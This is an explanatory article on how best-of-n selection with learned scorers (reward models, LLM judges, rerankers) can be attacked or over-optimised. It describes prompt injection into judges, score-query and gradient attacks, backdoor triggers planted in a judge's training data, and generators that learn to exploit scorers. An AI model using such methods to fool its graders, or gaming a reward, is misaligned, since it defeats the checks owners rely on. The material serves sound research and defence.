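# Best-of-n Selection Under Attack: How a Learned Scorer Can Be Led to Pick the Wrong Answer

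## How best-of-n selection works and where an attacker can reach it

Best-of-n selection improves an AI system's answers at the time of use, without retraining the model that writes them. That model, the generator, produces n answers to the same prompt. These answers are called candidates, and together they form the pool. A second model, the scorer, gives each candidate a numerical score, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The score only approximates the answer's true quality, meaning whether it is correct, helpful or safe, which is what the system's owner cares about. Researchers call true quality the true or gold reward. An attack on best-of-n selection raises an answer's score without raising its true quality.

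Best-of-n selection is also called rejection sampling or reranking. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* describes it as perhaps the simplest way to optimise a stand-in for a goal that is impractical to measure directly. In WebGPT, OpenAI's early system for answering questions by browsing the web, taking the best of 64 answers beat a version trained with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using a learned scoring model and the equivalent of 256 samples per question. Anthropic left the technique out of the released product, but the code editor Cursor shipped a version of it in late 2025. When several coding agents attempt the same task in parallel, a judge model compares the results and recommends one to the user.

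### From prompt to answer

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. For a prompt x, a generator with frozen weights draws candidates Y₁ to Yₙ independently. The scorer computes a score S(x, Y) for each. The system returns the candidate with the largest score, breaking ties at random, without using true quality, R(x, Y).

Only the order of the scores affects which answer is selected, so doubling every score or adding ten to each doesn't change the result. The system can return only one of the n candidates, so if all of them are bad, even a perfect scorer returns a bad answer.

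Suppose a user asks what a customer pays for a $50 jacket after the shop takes 20% off and then adds 10% sales tax. The right answer is $44. Here is a pool of five candidate answers, with invented scores.

| Candidate | Answer | How it reads | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $44 | The bare number | 1.1 |
| B | $44 | One line of working | 2.3 |
| C | $45 | Numbered steps and a closing "check", but the steps simply take 10% off $50 | 2.9 |
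| D | $40 | Short working that leaves out the tax | 0.4 |
| E | $55 | Short working that leaves out the discount | −0.6 |

The system returns C, which is wrong, because the scorer ranks it highest. Of the six possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the scorer orders four correctly, but it places C above both right answers. A majority vote, which Anthropic also tested, would have returned $44 because two candidates agree on it. Voting needs no scorer, but it works only when answers are short enough to match one another.

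### Four kinds of scorer

A reward model takes in a prompt and a whole answer and outputs one number. Developers use reward models to pick among candidates and also to train generators through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the number serves as the reward. The most common type, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is the Bradley-Terry reward model, which takes its name from a statistical model of paired comparisons. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that a person or an AI chose and one that they rejected. Let a be the score of the chosen answer and b the score of the rejected one. The model's probability that the chosen answer wins is

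p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

and the training loss is −log p. When a exceeds b by 2, p is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. When b exceeds a by 2, p is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, so training pushes hard to reverse the order. Read this way, the scores of C and B in the example (2.9 and 2.3) amount to a 65% chance that a human would prefer C.

Two features of this loss matter to an attacker. First, it depends only on the difference a − b, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Second, it covers only the collected pairs, so training does not directly fix the score of a text unlike anything in them, and that score may be high for no good reason.

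A process reward model grades each step in a chain of reasoning. To rank whole candidates, the system combines the step grades into one score, for instance by multiplying them or taking the lowest. Developers use these models mostly for mathematics and other multi-step problems, where an answer can contain an early mistake and still read well to the end.

An LLM judge is a general language model with grading instructions in its prompt. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) sorts judges by how many texts they receive at once. Pointwise judges give one text an absolute grade, pairwise judges choose between two, and listwise judges rank more than two. In each case the candidate's text sits in the same prompt as the grading instructions, so a candidate can carry instructions of its own. *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Yuan and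 colleagues, 2024) lists several uses of such judges, including search engines built on language models, the choice of software tools for an agent, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A model can also judge its own answers. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi had a language model check its own sampled answers and pick one, and performance kept improving as they scaled the procedure up.

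A reranker does the same job for search. A fast retriever pulls a shortlist from a large collection, and the reranker scores each document's relevance to the query. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) used shortlists of 100 passages from a collection of 8.8 million. They trained their rerankers with the Bradley-Terry loss, extended from two texts to eight, with one relevant passage against seven irrelevant ones. The mathematics is therefore nearly the same as for a reward model, but the candidates don't come from a generator the system's owner controls. On the open web, strangers write the documents, and some of them want theirs to rank first.

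### What counts as a successful attack

Attacks on chatbots are hard to measure because people disagree about which answers are harmful. Tamber and colleagues argue that attacks on scorers are easier to judge because an attack succeeds when a worse text outscores a better one. For a reward model, the attacker edits an answer that human raters rejected and succeeds if it then outscores the answer they chose. For a reranker, the attacker edits an irrelevant passage and succeeds if it ranks first. The test is looser when the attacker inserts an unrelated sentence. The researchers add the sentence to a good text and count any rise in score as a success, since unrelated material should never make a text look better.

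The same measure also applies without an attacker. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) starts from an exact scorer, damages one stage at a time, and measures "selection error", the probability that the damaged version picks the text with the lower true reward. A version that checked only the outcome had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance. A version that relied on a rough test of sufficiency chose wrongly about one time in five.

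This definition is right for a scorer, but it needs two cautions when applied to a whole system's output. First, an attacker's text has to outscore all n − 1 other candidates, and several of those may be good if the generator is strong, so a success rate from paired tests does not directly predict the success rate in a pool of 64. Second, if the pool contains no good answer, the system can fail even when its scorer ranks every candidate correctly.

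### Five ways for a bad candidate to win

What an attacker can do depends heavily on their access to the scorer. With no access, they have to write their text without feedback or practise on a different model. With access to scores, they can submit text, read the score and try again. With access to the scorer's weights, they can calculate which small change to the text should raise the score most, with far less guessing.

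Sometimes the scorer makes an error without any attacker. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested scorers on questions about videos and found that weak ones relied on an answer's position in the list instead of on the video. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the same kind of failure in robot control, where selection increasingly favoured overrated actions as n grew. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a single best-of-n call can exploit a scorer's mistake without any learning. The generator only has to produce, by chance, a text that the scorer overrates, and taking the maximum then selects it.

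An attacker who can add text to the candidate pool can influence the selection more directly. This text may be a web page that a search system will retrieve, a tool description that an agent will compare with others, or a contest entry that a judge model will grade. Many people can add such text without breaking into a system. Some attacks also need no access to the scorer. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive wording alone raised judges' marks for wrong mathematical solutions, and *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) found that short phrases developed against one judge also worked on judges the attacker had never tried.

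An attacker who can read the scores can search systematically. Tamber and colleagues tested simple misspellings and word swaps this way, scoring up to 256 variants of a text at each step for up to 512 steps. That allows about 131,000 score queries for a single text, which an owner who limits or monitors queries could well notice. They also tested HotFlip, an attack that uses the weights of the reward model or reranker to choose which words to replace.

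Shi and colleagues' attack on LLM judges also uses gradients, which an attacker can compute with access to the judge's weights. Their attacker has the added difficulty of not knowing the rival answers in advance. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the attacker first generates stand-in rivals, then optimises added text so that the judge picks the target answer over them. The optimisation also keeps the added text from looking too improbable, because some filters detect improbable text.

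The prompt is a third point of entry, and it affects every candidate at once. The attacker is a user, or someone whose text ends up in the user's prompt. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2025) search for prompts that make the candidates more alike while steering them towards harmful content. They assume full access to the generator and the selection method, but deliberately none to the scorer, since an attacker with that access could optimise against the score directly. For closed commercial models, they develop the prompts on a stand-in system and then transfer them. They count an attack as successful if the returned answer breaks a safety rule. The definition of Tamber and colleagues, which requires a worse text to outscore a better one, does not fit this kind of attack, because that need not happen when the prompt has made every candidate harmful.

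The generator can also come to exploit the scorer. Tamber and colleagues note that in RLHF the generator acts as an adversary of the reward model, because training strengthens whatever raises the reward, including tricks. A developer may cause this by accident, by training for too long against a flawed score, and a dishonest supplier could do it on purpose. Either way, the training requires only the scores and control over the generator. If the system then selects with the same reward model, the candidates are already adapted to its flaws, and drawing more of them offers little protection. A prompt can have a similar effect without changing the generator's weights. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised standing prompt used the judge's favoured vocabulary and raised one pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not improve.

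Finally, an attacker can corrupt the scorer before anyone uses it. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) plants a backdoor in a judge's training data, so that a chosen trigger in a candidate later inflates its score. The paper considers three attackers with different levels of access. The weakest plants text on the web that the judge's developers may collect. The second is a malicious annotator who supplies corrupted labels. The strongest, and the only one who needs access to the model itself, tampers with its weights. Even the weakest attacker measurably inflated scores. The attacker must also get the trigger into a candidate, so this attack is usually combined with inserting a candidate or controlling the generator.

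### Best-of-N jailbreaking is a different attack

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known attack with almost the same name as best-of-n selection. The attacker takes a harmful request that a model would normally refuse and sends it repeatedly with small random changes, such as scrambled letters or odd capitals, until one version gets a harmful answer. The experiments allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request. In this attack, the attacker does the repeated sampling and needs to see only the model's outputs.

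This process does not deceive a scorer. The attacker uses a grader, another language model, to check whether each answer is harmful, and wants it to be accurate because a false alarm would end the search before it had found a harmful answer. Hughes and colleagues therefore reviewed the flagged answers by hand. The prompt attack of Nahin and colleagues is also a jailbreak, but it targets a system that draws several candidates and chooses among them, so it belongs with the attacks on best-of-n selection.

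## Why picking the maximum magnifies scoring errors

A scorer that ranks most answers correctly can still pick bad ones. Best-of-n selection returns only the highest-scoring answer, so as n grows, its picks come from a smaller fraction of answers at the top of the score range. Scoring errors confined to that fraction barely change the scorer's average accuracy, but they can affect most of the answers the system returns.

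### Where in the ranking the winner comes from

We can see how thin the slice is by replacing each candidate's score with its percentile u, the fraction of the generator's ordinary answers to the same prompt that score lower. Ordinary answers are those drawn from the reference distribution, which is the distribution of the generator's answers without any selection. Switching to percentiles doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. As long as ties are rare, an ordinary answer is equally likely to fall at any percentile between 0 and 1.

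The winner falls below percentile u only if all n candidates do. Each one does so with probability u, so the chance for all of them is uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile:

density of the winner at u = n·u^(n−1)

At n = 1, the winner is equally likely to come from any percentile of the reference distribution. The share of winners from the top 1% is 15% at n = 16, 47% at n = 64, and nearly 100% at n = 1,000.

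If q(u) is the average true quality of answers at percentile u, the expected true quality of the winner is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

Everything that best-of-n can do for or to the owner of the system follows from the shape of q near its upper end.

The density never exceeds n, so selection can make a type of answer at most n times as likely as it was before. The winner outscores one new answer sampled without selection with probability n/(n+1), because each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to score highest. At n = 16, that probability is 94%. Random scores would produce the same win rate, so a high win rate on the scorer's own scale is not evidence of quality.

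### How far selection moves the answers

Researchers usually measure the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the returned answers from the reference distribution. Each returned answer has a ratio of its probability with selection to its probability without it, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the returned answers. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. A value of zero means that selection changes nothing.

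For best-of-n the ratio at percentile u is just the density n·u^(n−1). Its logarithm is log n + (n−1)·log u, and the average of log u over winners is −1/n. So

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

This comes to 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 5.91 nats at n = 1,000. In terms of probability, selection makes a typical returned answer about 6 times likelier in the first case and about 370 times likelier in the second. The growth is slow, since going from 16 to 1,000 candidates takes over sixty times as much computation and adds about four nats.

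Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as always exact. It is exact when scores vary continuously and the generator never produces the same answer twice. Real generators repeat themselves, and a repeated answer adds nothing to the pool. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the true value by at most 2n(n−1)δ. With δ at one in ten thousand and n = 16, that is under 0.05 nats, so the formula works well for long answers, which rarely recur word for word.

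The formula can be badly wrong for short outputs. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a generator with only two possible answers, each equally likely. Selection can at most return the preferred answer every time, which doubles its probability, no matter how many candidates the system draws. The true KL divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as the number of candidates increases.

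The formula depends on n but not on the scorer, so a perfect scorer and a useless one move the answers equally far from the reference distribution. An owner therefore can't tell from the KL divergence whether the answers improved.

### The winner's curse

When several bidders estimate what an item is worth, the highest estimate wins the auction but is usually too high, so the winner overpays. Economists call this the "winner's curse." *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to best-of-n, where the candidates are the bidders and their scores are the bids. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) had described the same effect in business decisions. A manager who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment if the estimates contain error.

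Picking the maximum inflates the winning score even when the scorer is unbiased. Suppose every candidate has a true quality of zero, and the scorer adds to each an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The average score is zero, but error alone raises the highest score to an average of 0.85 among three candidates, 1.77 among 16, and 3.24 among 1,000.

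The curse does not by itself make larger pools harmful. If true quality also varies normally, with the same spread as the error, then on average half of the winner's lead over the mean score comes from true quality and half from error. At n = 16 the winner's score averages 2.5, of which 1.25 is true quality. At n = 1,000 the score averages 4.6 and the true quality 2.3. As the pool grows, the score overstates the winner's quality by more, but that quality still rises. For it to fall, higher scores would have to go with lower true quality, on average, specifically among the highest scores.

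### A scorer that fails only in the top 5%

Here is an invented scorer for which something does. True quality equals the percentile u for every answer in the lower 95% of scores. In the top 5% it is zero, perhaps because those answers have hit on a style that the scorer loves and that makes them useless. The integral for V(n) then stops at 0.95 and gives

V(n) = n/(n+1) · 0.95^(n+1)

| n | Average score percentile of the winner | Winners from the top 5% | Expected true quality |
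|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 96% | 0.04 |

Quality peaks at n = 4. From n = 14 onwards, the system does worse than it would by returning a single random answer, and at n = 64 the answers it picks have almost no value. The scores rise all the way down the table, so an owner who watched only the scores would not see the decline.

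This scorer would pass an ordinary test because it gets about 90% of pairs right. It misorders a pair only when exactly one of the two answers comes from the top 5%. Gui and colleagues make the general point that developers grade reward models on averages over all answers, while best-of-n depends on very few of them.

Their analysis shows why expected quality starts to fall after n = 4. An extra candidate matters only if it beats the current winner, and the system then gains or loses the difference in quality between the two. The effect of adding one candidate to a pool of n therefore depends mainly on q around percentile n/(n+1). With four candidates that is the 80th percentile, and some of the jumps from there cross the cliff at the 95th. The fifth candidate brings an expected gain of 0.032 from the part of the curve that is still rising and an expected loss of 0.039 from the cliff. Every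 further candidate shifts the balance towards the loss.

### One turning point or several

Khalaf and colleagues published a theorem meant to show that the pattern is always this simple. It assumes that no two answers tie, that the scores have been converted to percentiles, and that true quality is bounded and not negative. It also assumes that stronger selection always shifts weight towards higher percentiles. Best-of-n meets this condition because the winner's density for a larger n, divided by its density for a smaller n, rises steadily with u.

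Under the theorem, expected true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or has exactly one turning point. There are therefore four regimes: quality can improve throughout, decline throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Rising and then falling is over-optimisation, or reward hacking, and the n at the peak is the hacking threshold. The paper's term for falling and then rising is "reward grokking".

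The theorem is too broad as stated, and an invented example contradicts it. Let true quality be 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles and between the 99th and 99.9th, and zero everywhere else. As n grows, expected quality rises to 0.63 at n = 3, falls to 0.27 at n = 26, rises to 0.70 at n = 256 and falls to 0.37 at n = 1,000. The proof relies on a rule that limits how often an average can change sign, but that rule applies to a fixed function, and the function in the proof changes with n.

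The missing condition is that q, the true quality at each score percentile, rises to one peak and then falls. Gui and colleagues prove that the curve of expected quality against n has no more turning points than q, so expected quality then also has at most one peak. Once an extra candidate fails to help, no later one will. If q peaks at a low percentile, the second candidate may already fail to help, in which case the best n is 1. With this condition added, the theorem and its four regimes hold, and the 5% example fits it.

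Real scorers may not satisfy the condition, especially when an owner averages over many prompts. Suppose we split the invented case in two, so that only answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles are good on half of the prompts, and only those between the 99th and 99.9th are good on the other half. Each prompt in the first half then has a single peak at a small n, and each prompt in the second has a single peak at a large n. The average over both still rises and falls twice, but at half the height. An owner therefore can't conclude from a dip in an average curve that results will get even worse at larger n, or from a recovery that they won't fall again.

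### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

The 5% scorer's errors are abrupt by design, but smoother errors can also make the top of the ranking unreliable. Whether they do depends largely on how often very large errors occur.

Each score is the true quality plus an error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition of a heavy-tailed error, which is that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. The normal distribution is light-tailed. Power laws, such as the Pareto distribution often used to model wealth, are heavy-tailed, and so is Student's t distribution, which looks like a normal curve with fatter tails. The Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exactly exponentially, is a borderline case that counts as light-tailed.

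Whether a very high score indicates a good answer depends on how much rarer larger scoring errors are than smaller ones. Suppose that half of the answers are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. A score of 4 could come from a good answer with an error of 3 or from a bad answer with an error of 4. The answer is probably good if an error of 4 is much rarer than an error of 3, but if the two are about equally rare, the score is little help in telling good answers from bad. The table shows this calculation for three error distributions of unit scale.

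| Error distribution | Odds of good to bad at a score of 4 | Odds at a score of 20 | Share of good winners as n grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 33 to 1 | 290 million to 1 | 100% |
| Laplace | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.5 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 50%, as with no selection |

Gui and colleagues prove the general version for bounded quality and errors independent of quality. Under normal errors, more candidates always help, and the winner's quality very slowly approaches the best available. Under Laplace errors, the benefit levels off. Under heavy-tailed errors, expected quality eventually falls back to that of a random answer, so if selection helped at any n, increasing n beyond some finite point lowers expected quality.

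The downturn in quality may appear only in very large pools. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, it appeared for t distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, whether the scores tracked quality closely or loosely. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall. Quality that rises over the tested range may therefore still fall in larger pools.

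#### Which heavy-tail results apply to best-of-n

The best-known results in *Catastrophic Goodhart* are about training a generator by reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence, not about best-of-n selection. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are heavy-tailed, some generator can get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true quality. It does this by giving a tiny probability to answers that the scorer enormously overrates.

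In best-of-n, the choice of n fixes how far the distribution of answers shifts, and no answer becomes more than n times as likely. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the winner's score grows no faster than a power of log n. This class excludes power laws, under which the largest error grows like a power of n rather than log n. The bound also applies to the score, not true quality, so the winner may still be no better than a random answer.

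Two other theorems by Kwa and colleagues do apply to best-of-n. They describe how the expected true quality of accepted answers changes when one accepts any answer that scores above a threshold and then raises the threshold. In best-of-n, the runner-up's score acts as the threshold, because once that score is known, the winner is equivalent to a random answer that scores above it. The runner-up's score rises with n. So if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the winner's expected quality returns to the average as n grows. If the error's tail is thinner than every exponential and quality has no upper limit, the winner's expected quality grows without limit.

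Capping or squashing the scores does not protect best-of-n from heavy tails, although Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward does prevent the catastrophic case in reinforcement learning. Squashing keeps the order of the scores, so the same candidate wins. A hard cap only creates ties among the top candidates, which the system then breaks at random.

#### When the size of the error depends on quality

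The results above on error tails assume that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to be false in practice. Without independence, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n selection fail badly. Suppose that correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2, because the scorer is less consistent about them. If both are equally common, an answer that scores 2 is twice as likely to be correct as wrong, but an answer that scores 4 is about six times as likely to be wrong as correct. Wrong answers supply nearly all of the extreme scores even though they score lower on average.

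Gui and colleagues prove that in cases like this the winner comes from the level of quality where the scorer's errors are most spread out, which can be worse than choosing at random. One of their simulated scorers failed this way with a rank accuracy of 83%. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the scorer is unbiased at every level of quality. It judges very good and very bad answers perfectly and makes normally distributed errors only on middling ones. Very high scores then go almost entirely to middling answers, because errors large enough to produce those scores are far more common than answers that deserve them.

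For problems with a checkable solution, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats selection as a comparison between the highest score among the correct answers and the highest score among the wrong ones. The system succeeds when the first is higher. If the generator is right with probability p, a pool of n answers holds about np correct ones and n(1−p) wrong ones. As n grows, the outcome soon depends on how fast each group's maximum score rises rather than on its average score. Maxima follow one of three patterns, depending on whether the scores have light tails, heavy tails or an upper limit.

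There is little evidence on the tails of real scorers. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens also looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores for such strings were ambiguous. A sample of 16,000 provides little evidence about events rarer than one in 16,000, and a light-tailed score only suggests a light-tailed error. Other researchers had nevertheless measured over-optimisation in small reward models. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that errors depend on quality, which seems more plausible than heavy tails that nobody has found.

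### A rare flaw and an inserted candidate

An attacker can exploit the selection of the highest-scoring answer by making an overrated type of answer more common, or by adding a single overrated text to the pool. Increasing n has opposite effects on the two attacks.

Suppose that, even without an attacker, one in 1,000 of the generator's answers contains a flaw that makes the scorer rate it above every answer without the flaw. Best-of-n then selects a flawed answer whenever at least one is in the pool. The probability of this rises with each additional candidate and equals 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1.6% at n = 16 and 63% at n = 1,000.

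Such a flaw is easy to miss in testing. A developer who reads 100 random answers has a 90% chance of seeing no example of it. Measuring the quality of the selected answers at n = 16 wouldn't reveal much either. Gui and colleagues show that an error confined to the top fraction δ of scores stays practically invisible until n approaches 1/δ, which is 1,000 here.

*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a result that the loss in true quality can grow like √n times the scorer's typical error while the scorer's own win rate climbs towards 100%. The same example explains why. If the scorer overrates each flawed answer by one point and scores all the others exactly, its root-mean-square error over ordinary answers is only 0.03 points. At n = 1,000, it overrates the winner by 0.63 points on average, about twenty times as much.

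An attacker who works through the prompt or the generator only has to make the flaw more frequent. Without selection, most users would never notice an increase from 0.1% to 1% of answers, but at n = 16 it raises the flaw's share of selected answers from 1.6% to 15%.

An inserted candidate behaves differently because there is only one of it. If it scores at the 99th percentile of honest scores and competes with n − 1 honest candidates, it wins when all of them score lower, which has probability 0.99^(n−1). The table compares both attacks using calculations for invented cases, not measurements of real systems.

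| What the attacker relies on | n = 16 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring flaw in 0.1% of ordinary answers | 1.6% | 9.5% | 63% |
| One inserted text at the 99th percentile | 86% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| One inserted text at the 99.9th percentile | 99% | 91% | 37% |
| One inserted text above every honest score | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding more honest candidates to the pool helps defend against a forged answer that scores well but not exceptionally. However, it also makes it more likely that one of the generator's own rare flawed answers will get the highest score and be picked.

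The defence weakens if the attacker can read scores before submitting. An attacker could write m drafts that score no better on the whole than honest answers, then submit only the highest-scoring one. Each of the m drafts and n − 1 honest rivals is equally likely to have the highest score, so the attacker wins with probability m/(m + n − 1). With 1,000 drafts, that probability is 99% against a pool of 16 and 91% against a pool of 100. The owner would have to draw about as many candidates as the attacker has drafts to bring the odds back to even.

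Adding more honest answers to the pool doesn't prevent a text from being selected if it scores higher than any honest answer can, and even gibberish can score that high.

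## What happens to quality as n grows when nobody attacks

In theory, the true quality of the selected answer can keep rising with n, level off or fall. To find out which happens with a given scorer, researchers need to know the true quality of thousands of answers, and paying people to judge that many is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by using a large reward model in place of human judges. Later researchers have mostly copied that design or used tasks whose answers a computer can check.

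### The curve from 2022

The stand-in, which Gao and colleagues called the gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, with the higher-scoring answer in each pair marked as the better one. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then used the smaller models to select answers in best-of-n and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

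As n grew, the winner's gold score first rose and then fell, following a simple formula:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here R is the gain in gold score over a single unselected answer, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n depends only on n. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the gain erodes. The gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at d = α/β.

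Doubling d quadruples the KL divergence, which grows only with the logarithm of n, so quality takes far more candidates to fall back to its starting level than to reach its peak. If quality peaks at n = 16, the formula predicts that it returns to its starting level at about n = 4,200. If it peaks at n = 100, it returns at about n = 5 million. A system can therefore be well past its hacking threshold and still do better than a single random answer.

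Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict the results of a new experiment with n up to 60,000. The formula has no lower limit, so it can't hold for every n if quality has one.

Larger scorers had a smaller β and reached higher peaks. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to answers unlike those in the scorer's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a scorer may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer.

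Scorers of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Using four times as many new comparisons helped a lot, but training four times on the same comparisons did not help. A larger generator gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller generator's.

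### More data raises the peak slowly

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found one for the height of its peak. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their scorers have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained scorers on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each scorer, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n they tried.

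This peak grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest scorers, log M fitted almost equally well, but M and √M fitted much worse. The pattern also held when added noise reversed a third of the labels.

This growth is very slow. As M goes from 600 to 300,000, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. If the rule still holds, another 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, would add about three quarters as much quality as the first did.

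Aouad and colleagues explain the limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. In their model, the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution, so the comparisons contain no information about any other answer. At most, the scorer can find the best of those 2M answers, and the maximum of 2M normal draws grows like √(log M). Quality must therefore stop rising as selection gets stronger, but this cap alone doesn't imply that it will fall.

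### Robots that choose among predicted actions

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* studies the same question on a simulated robot arm, which must handle objects without breaking safety rules, such as keeping clear of obstacles and human hands. At each decision, the generator proposes n short movement sequences, with n between 1 and 75. The scorer is a physics simulator rather than a learned model. It predicts the next five control steps for each sequence and weights safety and task progress equally.

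The researchers deliberately put errors into the simulator. One version misplaced objects, typically by about 10 centimetres in each direction. In two others, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. They ran 60 tasks ten times each and compared the results with those from an accurate simulator.

With the accurate simulator, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of runs completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8%. With the faulty simulators, it rose only to 47.0% on average, so their errors removed about half of the gain.

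Quality did fall in some tasks, which the researchers picked because they showed the effect. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion in the hardest tasks involving people dropped from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75. When the simulator misplaced objects, safe completion of a task of handing over a soda dropped from 50% at n = 5 to 10% at n = 75, though both of these rates come from only ten runs each.

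The researchers also took saved decisions and let the faulty simulator choose only among candidates it predicted to be safe. The number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Each extra candidate was another chance to draw an unsafe action that the simulator predicted to be safe, and a filter based on the same predictions could not have caught it.

#### A modest gain from softer selection

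Soft selection draws a candidate at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with its score, instead of always taking the top one. At n = 75, it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly. With misplaced objects, safe completion rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%.

These gains are uncertain. Each percentage comes from 600 runs, so a difference of 4.3 points is about one and a half standard errors if the runs are independent. The researchers also tried four degrees of softness, and the reported gain for each type of error came from a different one. The 53.0% is higher than the accurate simulator achieved with ordinary selection, so either luck played a part or soft selection helped in some way other than correcting the simulator's mistakes. Even an accurate five-step prediction covers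 little of a task that can last 200 steps.

The researchers also refitted the weights on safety and progress. With the new weights, safe completion in the tasks involving people rose from 80% at n = 30 to 86% at n = 75 instead of falling. But across all the held-out tasks, the new weights made little difference when the arm responded too strongly and made results worse when it responded too weakly.

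### Which flaws change the winner

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* compares different kinds of flaw in a scorer. The scorer rates explanations of why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool it uses and the requester's role. A program works out exactly which features determined the decision, so it can measure how well an explanation cites the right ones. The researchers damaged this scorer in seven ways. For six of them, the table gives the selection error, which is how often the worse text wins, counting a tie as half an error.

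| Flaw in the scorer | Average error in the score | Selection error |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the decision but not the reasons | 0.629 | 0.504 |
| Checks that the cited features are enough to settle the decision, but ignores irrelevant extras | 0.239 | 0.208 |
| Checks that the deciding features are present, but ignores irrelevant extras | 0.090 | 0.132 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.051 | 0.043 |
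| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.156 | 0.143 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.271 | 0.308 |
| Can't tell certain related features apart | 0.034 to 0.076 | 0.030 to 0.048 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.031 to 0.057 | 0.023 to 0.042 |

The average error in the score only roughly predicts how often the scorer picks the worse text. The scorer that looks for the deciding features has a much smaller average error than the one that misreads 15% of features, but it picks the worse text almost as often.

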